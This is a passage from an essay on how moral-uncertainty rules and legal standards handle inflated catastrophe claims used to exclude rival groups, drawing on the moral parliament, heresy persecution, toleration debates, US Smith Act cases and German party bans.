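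Szabo and his co-authors acknowledge this drawback and think that trimming by a moderate amount is probably the best compromise. For catastrophe claims, a moderate amount that works is hard to find. A decision-maker who trimmed possible outcomes in the same way, with $k=0.1$, would discard even an honest A's well-supported warning of a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000. The break-even credence for that loss was about one in 200, so $k$ would have to be below 0.005 to let through every warning worth acting on, but then anyone with a larger share than that could exaggerate freely.

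### The moral parliament

Another approach limits a theory's influence, however high the stakes it claims. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and trade votes before deciding. Newberry and Ord develop this proposal using proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. A majority then has a reason to bargain even with small minorities, since every vote against it adds to its chance of losing.

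Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 care about vertebrates as well, 10 care about all animals including clams, and 20 represent a strict ban on pork. Under the theory with the highest credence, the best choice is the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. The linguine is the most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and 60 badly want to avoid a 40 percent chance of pork.

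In the robot's parliament, a theory gains no power by naming higher stakes. Deontology has one delegate out of 100, and so a 1 percent chance of sending the robot right, whether it rates the left room at −10,000 or −10 million. A theory's delegates can still win on the issues that matter most to it, but only by giving up votes on others. Bostrom's example is someone with 10 percent credence in utilitarianism and 90 percent in egoism, who might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) calls the underlying principle Proportional Say, meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its numbers.

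Bargaining theory offers similar protection without voting. The Nash solution picks the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed. Multiplying one party's numbers by 1,000 multiplies every option's product by 1,000, so the choice stays the same. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of this to moral theories. They find that it does much of what they hoped, but they consider it an open question whether it is better than a version of expected choiceworthiness that uses the structure of the theories' evaluations to put them on a common scale.

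The parliament's main defect is that its verdicts can be circular. Suppose three theories each have a third of the credence. The first ranks the options X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Newberry and Ord also point out that a parliament that decides one issue at a time can make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. Bargaining over all the decisions at once would solve this, but the bargain would be too large for anyone to work out.

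### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Newberry and Ord regard circular verdicts as almost unavoidable for a theory that avoids fanaticism, and cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the fullest version. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

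Someone who accepts every swap is reckless, because they would give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger one. Refusing one of the swaps, however much the devil raises the prize, is timid, because it lets a tiny drop in probability outweigh any gain. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which is intransitive, like the parliament's preference for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Every rule for ranking risky options has at least one of these faults. If no slight drop in probability is ever decisive, a long enough chain of swaps leads from certainty to any tiny probability, and transitivity makes the last ticket better than the first.

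The argument also applies to losses, and A's case for excluding B is about avoiding a loss. A reckless decision-maker will accept the certain loss of excluding B to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of something sufficiently worse, so A can persuade such a person by claiming a large enough catastrophe. A timid decision-maker will at some point refuse to accept a slightly higher risk of a small disaster in exchange for avoiding a far larger one. Beckstead and Thomas think their objections to timidity are especially strong for bad outcomes, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

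Moral uncertainty makes recklessness harder to avoid. Suppose a person ranks prospects by expected utility and always prefers an option that is better on some theories and at least as good on the rest. Then their own utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, each with a positive weight:

$$u=\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2+\dots+\alpha_nu_n$$

If any $u_i$ is unbounded, so is $u$. A decision-maker who bounds value to resist a mugger therefore becomes reckless again by giving a little credence to a theory on which value is unbounded.

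### From theories to groups

When MacAskill and his co-authors compare voting rules for moral theories, they set aside one of the usual tests, resistance to strategic voting. They see no need to worry about theories "lying", because the decision-maker already knows what each theory implies. For theories that only rank the options, they recommend the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The rule then weights these scores by the decision-maker's credence in each theory.

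Groups that want a share of the future can gain by lying under the Borda rule. Suppose an assembly can include B, exclude B, or allow a free-for-all that everyone considers the worst option. A majority of 55 percent prefers inclusion to exclusion, and the other 45 percent prefers exclusion to inclusion. Inclusion wins with a Borda score of 1.1 to 0.9. Now the minority claims that including B would be even worse than the free-for-all. The score for inclusion falls to 0.2, and exclusion wins with 0.9. This catastrophe claim works without any figure attached, and any minority larger than a third could do the same. Taking the median would still have led to inclusion, since 55 percent is a majority.

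Expected choiceworthiness is more dangerous when it combines the views of groups than when one person uses it. MacAskill and his co-authors count a theory with the same structure but 1,000 times the stakes as a separate theory with its own credence, so a person can give the inflated version less credence. In an assembly that weights groups by their number of supporters, A keeps the same weight whatever it claims. Suppose the other 99 percent rate including B at −2.5 and excluding it at −7.5, the same values as in the expected-value calculation before A made its claim. A, with 1 percent, rates inclusion at −1,000 and exclusion at 0. The weighted totals are about −12.5 for inclusion and −7.4 for exclusion, so the assembly excludes B. When the decision-maker gave the same claim a credence of one in a million, it shifted the balance by only 0.001. The assembly excludes B even if nobody outside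 A believes the claim, and whether or not A is sincere.

Discounting shaky forecasts doesn't prevent this. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats credences as the proportions of people who support each theory, and proposes lowering a theory's weight where its verdict depends on an unreliable prediction. In the paper's example, a robot must choose between a patient and a store of insulin that matters most if a military blockade continues. The utilitarian verdict on the insulin has its weight multiplied by 0.1, because the robot has little time to forecast the blockade. A's prediction about B surely deserves a smaller factor. But if the factor is above zero and doesn't shrink as the claimed loss grows, A can cancel it by claiming a larger loss. For a factor of 0.1, the claimed loss would have to be ten times as large.

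The theorems on trimming and the median also apply to groups, because they concern only the numbers that go into the rule. However, a group can change its weight in ways that a theory can't. With trimming at 10 percent, the rule would ignore a party with 6 percent that rated the robot's rooms as deontology does. If there were two such parties with 6 percent each, the rule would discard one and keep the other, which would be enough to send the robot right. Groups can also recruit members, merge or pay for support, so a threshold that protects against small parties gives those parties a reason to form alliances.

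Less of the moral parliament carries over to real groups. To avoid ever acting on an option that hardly anyone supports, both Bostrom and Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, then choose the option with the most votes without the delegates ever finding out. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through this in time. Because their delegates are imaginary, they can also assume away the incentive to misreport preferences, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows exists in most voting systems. Real groups would need either a genuine lottery, in which a party with 1 percent of the votes has a 1 percent chance of shutting its rivals out of the future for good, or an ordinary vote, in which 51 percent can exclude 49. Inflated numbers would still not affect the Nash solution, but real groups can change what happens if talks fail.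 A group that builds weapons can make failure worse for everyone else and so get a better bargain.

Some decisions don't require a common verdict. Many philanthropists already give each cause resources in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend it, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining approach to this practice in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. If an assembly divided the future in proportion to each group's support, group A would gain nothing by accusing group B of planning a catastrophe, since A would have no say over B's share. B would receive that share even if A could prove the accusation.

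## Heresy and eternal damnation: exclusion on infinite stakes

The losses A claimed were finite, so a low enough credence in them could always offset their size. An infinite loss cannot be offset this way, because infinity multiplied by any credence above zero is still infinity. For centuries Christian theologians argued from an infinite loss, the eternal damnation of souls, and rulers executed people for heresy. Opponents of persecution needed a reply that would persuade even people who were certain hell was real.

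### Forged money and corrupted faith

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition, 1947), asked whether the Church should tolerate heretics. By a heretic he meant someone who professes Christianity but corrupts its doctrines, which leaves out Jews and pagans. He compared heretics with forgers, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers justly put forgers to death for corrupting money, which supports life on earth.
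2. Heretics corrupt the faith, which gives life to the soul.
3. Corrupting what gives life to the soul is much graver than corrupting what supports life on earth.
4. If death is a just punishment for one crime, it is also just for a much graver one.
5. So rulers may justly put convicted heretics to death.

The unlimited harm enters at the third step, because forged money can ruin people only in this life, while a lost soul is lost forever. In his next article, Aquinas ranks eternal salvation above all temporal goods, including life itself. He doesn't calculate with infinite numbers, but this strict ranking has the same effect as giving salvation infinite value. He adds that charity doesn't oblige us to wish someone temporal goods if their having them might hinder the salvation of many, so a mere possibility of harm is enough, as it was under maximin.

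Aquinas also argues from the danger to others. If a heretic is still stubborn after two warnings, the Church gives up hope of converting him and considers everyone else's salvation. Aquinas quotes St Jerome on Arius, a priest who denied that Christ was fully God. Jerome wrote that Arius was a single spark in Alexandria, but because nobody put it out at once, the whole earth went up in flames.

The procedure had real safeguards besides the two warnings. Aquinas exempts people who hold a false opinion without obstinacy and are ready to correct it, and people who disagree about matters the Church hasn't yet defined. But these safeguards only concern whether the accused is a heretic. No step tests the catastrophe claim, which was about how many souls his teaching would lead to damnation. The Church, with the pope as its chief authority, also decided which doctrines counted as heresy, so the threshold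 for evidence was set by the party making the claim, which had a stake in the outcome.

Executing a heretic also risks an eternal loss, since the dead can no longer repent and the execution may itself send a soul to hell. Aquinas considers this objection and answers that a heretic who ignores two warnings is already lost. Elsewhere he prefers the good of the many to the good of one. But expected value can't settle a choice between two infinite losses. Counting souls instead requires estimating how many people the heretic would mislead and how likely that is, and the infinite stake had seemed to make those estimates unnecessary. Aquinas's argument also does badly on the reversal test, since heretics could say that silencing them would keep souls from the truth.

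### Whether force can change beliefs

Curley (2022), in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, reconstructs St Augustine's argument for using force against the Donatists, a rival Christian group. In this reconstruction, love sometimes requires force because love requires us to seek our neighbour's good, salvation outweighs every earthly harm, salvation requires correct beliefs, and force can sometimes produce them.

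John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, was perhaps the most influential defender of toleration. He could hardly dispute the stakes of damnation, because he had used a version of Pascal's wager to argue that the bare possibility of infinite misery is reason enough to live virtuously. He therefore attacked the claim that force can change what people believe.

Curley finds this reply weak. Locke's critic Jonathan Proast answered that force can make people listen to arguments they would otherwise ignore. Augustine had once shared Locke's doubt, but gave it up after his own city, formerly Donatist, turned Catholic out of fear of the imperial laws. In Spain, mobs forced many Jews to accept baptism in 1391, and the historian Benzion Netanyahu argued that by the mid-1400s most of these converts and their descendants wanted to be Christians. Aquinas's case for executing heretics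 doesn't depend on changing their minds, because execution stops them from misleading others.

### A licence for every sect

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who had moved to Rotterdam, found a better reply. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected French Protestants. Kilcullen and Kukathas, in *Bayle & Religious Conflict*, report that Bayle's brother died in prison that year, after the authorities arrested him over one of Bayle's books because they couldn't catch Bayle himself. The next year, Bayle published *A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23*. The verse, from a parable about a feast, contains the words "compel them to come in", which Christians since Augustine had used to justify forced conversion.

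Bayle starts from the premise that acting against one's conscience is always a sin, because it means choosing to do what one believes God forbids. If God had commanded Christians to establish the truth by fire and sword, the command would bind everyone who received it, and each person could obey only by acting on what they believed to be true. In the same way, a son obeys the commandment to honour his father by honouring the man he believes to be his father, even if he is mistaken. A Socinian, who denied the Trinity, would therefore have to persecute Catholics and Calvinists, just as they would have to persecute him. Bayle thinks it impossible that God gave such a command.

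He imagines a persecuted church that becomes the stronger party in another country. It could thank its old persecutors for teaching it that God wants the faithful to distress false churches, and then persecute them in turn. Better arguments for persecution will therefore be more useful to the persecutors' enemies.

Locke's *Letter concerning Toleration* (1689) describes two Christian churches among the Turks, who laugh as each church claims the right to take away the other's property and freedom. Locke argues that granting this right to the orthodox church settles nothing, because "every church is orthodox to itself". He also suspected that people who boast of their orthodoxy want power over others.

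### The answer that only the true church may persecute

In 1553 Geneva burned Michael Servetus for his views on the Trinity, after a prosecution led by the reformer John Calvin. According to Kilcullen and Kukathas, Calvin foresaw that Catholics could use his defence of the execution to justify persecuting Protestants, and he replied that Catholics had no right to do so because the Protestants were correct.

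This is logically consistent, because a person can accept that the true church may persecute without accepting that any church that believes itself true may do so. In a reply to Locke reprinted in *Locke on Toleration*, Proast complained that Locke had altered the question. Proast had defended force on behalf of the true religion, and denied that this would oblige every magistrate to use force for whatever religion he believed to be true.

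But in practice the two rules lead to the same conduct, because people can act only on what they believe to be true. Suppose ten churches that contradict one another all accept that only the true church may persecute, and each sincerely believes it is the true one. All ten will persecute, and at least nine will unknowingly break the rule. Locke argues in *A Third Letter for Toleration* (1692) that people can only have duties they are able to carry out, so a magistrate can't have a duty to use force only for the true religion unless he can tell which religion is true. If everyone could tell, the churches would not disagree and the rule would be unnecessary.

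Bayle says the same about the charge of blasphemy. Servetus's judges convicted him under a definition he rejected, and pagans could have used the same method to convict the first Christians, who harshly insulted the pagan gods. Bayle wanted such charges to rest on a principle that accuser and accused both accept. Otherwise each side begins with "I am in the right, you in the wrong" and the argument can go no further.

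A persecutor might reply that he has no interest in a shared rule, because he has the truth and souls are at stake. Bayle's argument gives him a reason to worry even if he is right about God, since the licence to persecute also extends to nine churches that he thinks are leading people to hell. He can ignore this only if he expects his own church to be the strongest everywhere.

Solère reports that many commentators see a flaw in Bayle's theory, known as the problem of the conscientious persecutor. If people must always obey their consciences, someone who sincerely believes in persecution must persecute. One of Bayle's replies is that such people are seldom sincere in the way that would excuse them, since hatred or carelessness usually shaped their beliefs. This would be hard to establish in any particular case. His more useful proposal is to keep would-be persecutors from gaining the power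 to act on their convictions. He also lets the magistrate punish a man who kills on grounds of conscience. Both restrictions depend on what people do or would do to others, which can be investigated without first deciding whose religion is true.

*Toleration without limits*, a 2017 chapter on Bayle, extends his argument from religion to morality. It argues that people who disagree about moral truth can't settle the limits of toleration by appealing to it. A would then have to do more than call B's values evil, because that is what they disagree about.

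### Evidence acceptable to all

Bayle's demand for common principles does not specify what those principles should be or how much evidence they should require. Rawls (1999) gives the best-known answer in *A Theory of Justice*. He asks what rules people would choose in an "original position", where they know that they have religious and moral convictions but not which ones. Nobody there would agree to let one church define religious truth for everyone, because that church might condemn their own.

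They would, however, agree to protect public order, since all of them need it whatever they believe. Rawls therefore allows the state to limit liberty of conscience only when there is a reasonable expectation that not doing so will damage public order. That expectation must rest on evidence and reasoning everyone can accept, which means ordinary observation, common sense and uncontroversial scientific methods. The damage must also be "reasonably certain or imminent". Rawls says a possible harm is never enough, and in certain cases even a probable one isn't.

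He applies this to Aquinas by name. Anyone can observe that forgery damages trade, but only dogma, not commonly recognised reasoning, supports the claims that the soul lives by faith and that souls are safe only if the Church suppresses heresy. The argument therefore fails at its second step, before anyone compares the size of the harms, so raising the stakes from many souls to all of them would make no difference.

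Rawls doesn't have to say that Aquinas was wrong, because he applies his rules of evidence only to questions of justice and leaves open how far they hold in philosophy or science. A court does something similar when it excludes hearsay that may well be true. A citizen can believe and preach that heresy leads to hell, and try to convert the neighbours, but can't use that belief to justify taking away their liberty. A warning that a sect would itself torture unbelievers is different, because others could look for evidence of the conduct it predicts.

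Rawls deals separately with intolerant sects, which would suppress others if they could. He thinks such a sect has no right to complain if others treat it by its own principle, but that they may restrict it only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. A group that has talked itself into believing its own accusations therefore still has to give reasons for them. While the constitution is secure, Rawls would leave the sect free, partly because he expects people who benefit from liberty to grow attached to it. Bayle had earlier taken a similar view of the Roman Empire, where he thought the pagans had largely forfeited toleration by persecuting Christians, but that the Christian emperors should have spared them once they were too weak to resume the persecution.

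In the dispute over B, this standard keeps A from benefiting by claiming a larger loss, but it also rules out some warnings worth acting on. When an honest A could show a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, excluding B was better by about 95 in expectation. One in ten is far from reasonably certain, so Rawls's standard would probably let B in. Rawls accepts this drawback because he gives liberty priority and refuses to trade it against a sum of advantages. The drawback is easier to accept for a state that can act later if the danger grows than for an assembly that can divide the galaxies only once.

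### Dangers that few can see

Critics can object that evidence "acceptable to all" will in practice mean evidence acceptable to most. Locke himself refused toleration to atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them, which must have seemed obvious to many of his readers. Bayle had argued in 1682, against widespread belief, that a society of atheists could endure. Taking "all" literally would have protected the atheists, since they would have rejected the evidence against them. But it would also have let any group, including a dangerous one, veto the evidence against itself.

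Shared standards can also lead people to dismiss a real danger. Curley repeats Locke's story of a Dutch ambassador who told the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew hard enough to bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but he was sure this one was a lie. By his court's standards, he was being reasonable. Someone who had lived among B's people and seen where their doctrine was heading might meet the same disbelief.

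The best reply is that the standard should apply to methods of reasoning, not to existing opinions. The king could have sent someone to Holland in winter. A minority that sees a danger can likewise point to something others can check, and a majority that relies on its prejudices doesn't meet the standard. Rawls uses Locke's mistake to make this point. Locke made a claim about public order, as did Rousseau, who wouldn't tolerate sects that regarded outsiders as damned. Rawls thinks more experience would have shown both men that they were wrong. Experience could never have corrected Aquinas, because nobody can observe who is damned.

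This reply works only if there is time to check. Rawls admits that an intolerant sect may be so strong at the start, or grow so fast, that free institutions can't win it over. He calls this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone can't resolve, and says whether to restrict the sect depends on the circumstances. Someone has to judge how strong the sect is and how soon it could act, usually while its rivals insist there is no time left.

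## American communists: from discounted danger to imminent harm

In 1949 a New York jury convicted Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the American Communist Party. The judges who heard their appeals had to decide how strong a hostile group was, how soon it might act, and how much those facts mattered. At first they held that a terrible enough danger could justify prison even if it was improbable. By 1969 the government had to show that illegal action was likely and imminent.

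### Gravity discounted by improbability

The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to teach that people had a duty to overthrow the government by force, or to organise a group that taught this. Prosecutors charged the eleven Communist Party leaders with conspiring to organise the party and to teach the necessity of violent revolution, not with attempting a revolt. Since 1919, American courts had often judged such speech by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's test of whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of an evil that the government had a right to prevent.

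Judge Learned Hand restated this test in the first appeal, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950). A court must ask, he wrote, whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies as much restriction of speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. If $p$ is the probability of the evil, $G$ its gravity and $C$ the harm done by the restriction, suppression is justified when

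$$p\,G > C$$

This is an expected-value rule, and the probability it requires, $C/G$, shrinks as the evil grows. Suppose that jailing a party's leaders does 100 units of harm and a successful revolution would do 100 million. The rule then justifies jailing them if the chance of revolution is above one in a million. If a prosecutor convinces the court that the revolution would be ten times worse, any chance above one in ten million is enough.

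Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" instead of "remoteness". He thought it irrational to prevent an immediate evil but tolerate an equally probable distant one, unless we are indifferent to the people who come after us. He admitted, however, that guesses about the more distant future are less reliable.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the six, adopted Hand's wording. He argued that the government needn't wait "until the putsch is about to be executed", because the danger already exists if leaders are training a disciplined group to strike when the time is right. He also refused to make the probability of success the criterion, reasoning that even a hopeless revolt damages a country. German judges later treated the question of probability as central.

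This last argument is easy to misuse in Hand's formula. A hopeless revolt is more likely than a successful one, but it also does far less harm, so each probability has to go with its own harm. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of an attempt, which would do 100 units of harm by itself and would have a one in a million chance of succeeding. The expected loss is about

$$0.1\times\left(100+10^{-6}\times 10^{8}\right)=20$$

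which is too little to justify 100 units of repression. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the harm of a success gives 10 million instead. Vinson did no such sum, but he called protection from overthrow "the ultimate value of any society" and then found it sufficient that a group was ready to make the attempt.

### Who estimated the danger

The jury did not decide how dangerous the party was. The trial lasted nine months and produced a 16,000-page record, but the judge told the jurors to decide only what the defendants had conspired to teach and whether they meant to overthrow the government as soon as circumstances allowed. He had already found, as a matter of law, that this would be dangerous enough to punish, and he told the jurors not to concern themselves with that finding. Vinson agreed that the question was for the judge to decide.

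Hand based his own estimate largely on world events in the summer of 1948, when the grand jury indicted the defendants. The Soviet Union was blockading Berlin, communist parties were strong in most of Western Europe, and any border incident might have led to war. He could not see how anyone could ask for a more probable danger. But his evidence mostly concerned the chance of war with the Soviet Union. Whether American communists could have exploited such a war depended on their own strength, and he said only that the party was disciplined and widespread and had thousands of members.

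Justice Felix Frankfurter voted to uphold the convictions but thought judges were badly placed to make such forecasts. In his view, Congress had weighed security against free speech, and the Court should overrule it only if its judgment had no reasonable basis. He found a basis partly in material from outside the trial, including the FBI director's testimony to a congressional committee, which he cited as evidence that the party had at least 60,000 members. He conceded that no reliable data traced sabotage or espionage directly to the defendants, and he quoted the diplomat George Kennan, who considered the party a tiny minority out of touch with most Americans. Deferring to Congress also left the estimate of the danger to people with a stake in it, who belonged to the government that the communists wanted to overthrow and to parties that competed with them for votes.

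Justice William O. Douglas complained in dissent that nobody had shown how strong the Communist Party was, including how many members it had, what positions they held in industry and government, and how far they had infiltrated the police, the armed services and the power plants. He found nothing about this in the record, which showed people teaching Marxism-Leninism, chiefly from four books. If judges were going to rely on common knowledge, he thought, it suggested that communists posed little threat, because they had never done respectably in an American election and the FBI knew who they were. He quoted the warning "Men feared witches and burnt women" from an earlier justice, Louis Brandeis.

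The majority had some evidence of a threat. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and the jury found that these defendants wanted a violent revolution. The absence of a revolt doesn't prove that Hand's estimate was too high, since improbable disasters usually don't happen. But the defendants went to prison on an estimate they had no proper chance to contest.

### Urging people to act

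Prosecutors moved on to the party's second-rank officials. They won every case that came to trial between 1951 and 1956, according to Murphy's article *Yates v. United States*. The Yates case ended that run.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Yates v. United States* (1957) concerned fourteen party leaders in California. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the lower courts had misread *Dennis*. The Smith Act applied to people who urged others to do something, now or in the future, and not to those who merely urged them to believe something. The government could still punish the leaders of a group that was preparing for later violence, but only if the group was large, cohesive and inclined to action, and the circumstances made it reasonable to expect that it would act.

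Harlan then reviewed the evidence and called it "strikingly deficient". He found about half a dozen scattered incidents that might count as calls to forcible action, and most of them either had nothing to do with the defendants or had happened many years before the period in question. The Court ordered the acquittal of five defendants and allowed the government to retry the other nine. According to the Tarlton Law Library, Justice Tom Clark dissented because he thought the evidence resembled that in *Dennis*. If he was right, the outcome differed because the Court applied a stricter standard, not because the defendants had acted differently. The political mood may also have helped. In 1951 Justice Hugo Black had hoped that a later Court would protect such speech "in calmer times". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Yates v. United States* credits the decision with virtually ending prosecutions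 of American communists.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Noto v. United States* (1961) shows how much evidence the new standard required. Witnesses reported that John Noto, a party official in upstate New York, had talked of one day standing a reporter against a wall and shooting him, and had discussed placing party members in key factory departments. Justice Harlan accepted that the remarks might indicate what to expect if the party ever took power. But they didn't prove that the party was now calling for violence, and the Court reversed Noto's conviction. How B would behave in power is the main question for anyone deciding whether to give B a share of the future, so anyone applying this standard would have to disregard some relevant evidence.

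Another drawback, in Black's view, was that the government needs a permanent staff of informers to prove what a secretive party currently advocates. At least two of the witnesses against Noto had worked for the government inside the party.

### Intent, imminence and likelihood

The modern test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Ku Klux Klan leader. He had invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm, where twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. He said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people, there might have to be some "revengeance". He also announced a march on Congress by 400,000 people on 4 July. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a law against advocating violence for political ends.

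The Supreme Court struck down the Ohio law because it punished mere advocacy. The Court held that a state may forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and their words are likely to produce it. It cited *Dennis* as though that decision had already followed this principle. Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, wrote that the decision had distorted the old danger test "beyond recognition".

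Under the new rule, the gravity of a harm can no longer make up for its low probability, as it could under Hand's formula if the harm was grave enough. Describing a revolution as ten times worse does not show that it is likely or that it will happen soon.

### Why imminence is harder to inflate

People can describe a future as bad as they like, and nobody can inspect it. A claim that a group is about to attack is mostly about the present, so others can check whether the group has weapons, a plan and people in position. In *Dennis*, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a court can judge the danger from a hot-headed speech on a street corner because, by the time of the trial, the danger has either matured or was never there.

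False alarms also discredit a claimant sooner when the predicted harm is imminent. If A says that B will strike next month and nothing happens, people will be slower to believe A the next time. If A says that B will ruin the galaxy in 10,000 years, A will never face that loss of trust. The Klansman's boast was of the first kind, because anyone could have counted the marchers on 4 July.

A requirement of imminence protects people only if judges insist on proof. Holmes's original test required a present danger, but in 1919 he and his colleagues upheld the convictions of one man for conspiring to circulate 15,000 leaflets against the draft and another for a single anti-war speech. In *Brandenburg*, Douglas later described the threats in such cases as "often loud but always puny". An accuser can also use false urgency to rush a decision before anyone has checked the facts, or provoke a rival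 into doing something that looks threatening.

The strict test will sometimes protect speech that does more harm than good. In *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Sunstein (2016) notes that other American regulators may act when the benefits justify the costs, and he finds it hard to explain in principle why speech should be different. Yet he thinks the danger test probably justified its costs in the United States between 1960 and 2001. He is less sure that it does today, particularly for terrorist recruitment and certain kinds of fake news. If officials tend to overestimate danger, forbidding them to weigh costs and benefits case by case can give better results than letting them do so. The judges in *Dennis* seem to have overestimated it, since they took the party's strength largely on trust.

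### When the last chance comes early

Jackson would not apply the danger test to an organised conspiracy, because the test would let the government act only when it was "too late". His example was Czechoslovakia, where the communists joined the government as an ordinary party, put reliable members in charge of the police and the information services, and waited for a crisis. They then took power almost without bloodshed. Hand similarly argued that patient conspirators act when their opponents are weakest, so an opponent who waits for an imminent threat lets them choose the moment.

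Richard Posner, a judge and leading figure in the economic study of law, later turned Hand's test into a fuller formula. As Price (2009), in *Free speech by the numbers*, sets it out, the expected harm from speech includes the term

$$\frac{pH}{(1+d)^n}$$

where $H$ is the harm, $n$ is how far off it is and $d$ is a discount rate. Unlike Hand, Posner therefore gives a distant harm less weight than an equally probable near one. At 1 percent a year, a harm 1,000 years away counts for about 1/21,000 of its full size. This shrinks honest warnings as much as false ones, and A can cancel it by claiming a loss 21,000 times larger. Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, a critique of Posner's approach, concludes that economic reasoning can help judges only if they fully recognise its limits.

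The case for acting early is strongest where lock-in is a danger, meaning that one set of values or institutions could come to control the future and could no longer be changed. Suppose B will gain permanent control in year 10 and do something terrible with it in year 1,000. If "imminent" means within a year, the test doesn't allow action until year 999, which is 989 years too late, however strong the evidence about B's intentions.

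Lock-in also undermines one of the best arguments for patience. *On “Clear and Present Danger”* objects that a danger test can interrupt the competition between ideas just as one starts to win people over. Holmes himself wrote in 1925 that if most of the community was destined to accept proletarian dictatorship, free speech meant letting those beliefs prevail. That view is easier to accept if people can later change their minds, which lock-in would prevent.

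The test can be repaired by measuring imminence from the last chance to prevent the harm instead of from the harm itself. This fits the original reasons for caring about imminence. Brandeis thought the remedy for a falsehood was more speech, as long as there was time to expose it through discussion. Hand agreed that immediacy mattered only because an interval might weaken the effect of the words. Under the repaired test, the assembly in the example could act against B in year 9 if it had good evidence of what B intended and was likely to do.

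But the repair makes imminence a much less useful filter. If an assembly divides the galaxies permanently, the last chance to stop each group comes on the same day. A can then truthfully say that time is running out, even if B is harmless. The decision therefore depends on intent and likelihood. Following *Yates*, the assembly could ask whether B's leaders are urging people to act, and whether B has the numbers, discipline and means to do what A fears.

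The assembly would also have to decide how likely the harm must be. If it used the ordinary meaning of "likely", it would reject a one-in-ten warning even from an honest A. It could set the minimum at one in ten, provided it does so in advance and doesn't lower it for larger claimed losses. A would then gain nothing by raising the claimed loss from 1,000 to a million, but a B with a one-in-twenty chance of ruining everything would be admitted.

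Hand's requirement that a restriction go no further than necessary is also useful here. If the assembly can give B a share that it can later take back, it has more time to gather evidence before its last chance to stop B. Frankfurter defended the Court's deference to Congress partly on the ground that "nothing irrevocable is done", since voters and their representatives could still change the law. Permanently excluding B, however, would be irrevocable, and would itself be a form of lock-in.

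## German party bans: proof that success is possible

The people who wrote West Germany's constitution in 1948 and 1949 had seen the National Socialists compete in elections, enter government legally in January 1933 and outlaw every other party within six months. The new constitution, the Basic Law, therefore lets judges ban a party well before it is able to seize power. In 1956 they banned one without asking whether it could ever succeed, but since 2017 they have required evidence that a party might succeed.

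### A democracy that defends itself

Article 21 of the Basic Law protects the freedom of political parties. But the Federal Constitutional Court must declare a party unconstitutional and dissolve it if the party's aims or its supporters' conduct show that it is working to weaken or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the state's survival. Germans call this militant democracy, based on the idea that a constitution need not protect attempts to abolish the freedoms it guarantees.

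Rivals could easily abuse a phrase as vague as "free democratic basic order". In its judgment on the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) limited the phrase to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. So nobody can get a party banned merely because it wants a different constitution. A party may call for a constitutional monarchy, a centralised state or referendums in place of parliament, but not for a one-party state.

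The Court has banned two parties, both in its early years: the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, in 1952, and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956. The KPD had won only 2.2 percent of the vote in 1953. The judges held that they could ban a party even if it appeared to have no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. Chief Justice Vinson had reasoned similarly about American communists in 1951.

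Under the 1956 rule, a party's rivals have little reason to exaggerate how much damage it could do, because that doesn't affect whether the court bans it. But rivals who can prove bad intentions don't have to show that anyone is in danger, so the rule can exclude groups that pose no threat.

### Aims, active pursuit and possible success

The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, applied for a ban on the NPD in December 2013. The Court's January 2017 ruling had three parts.

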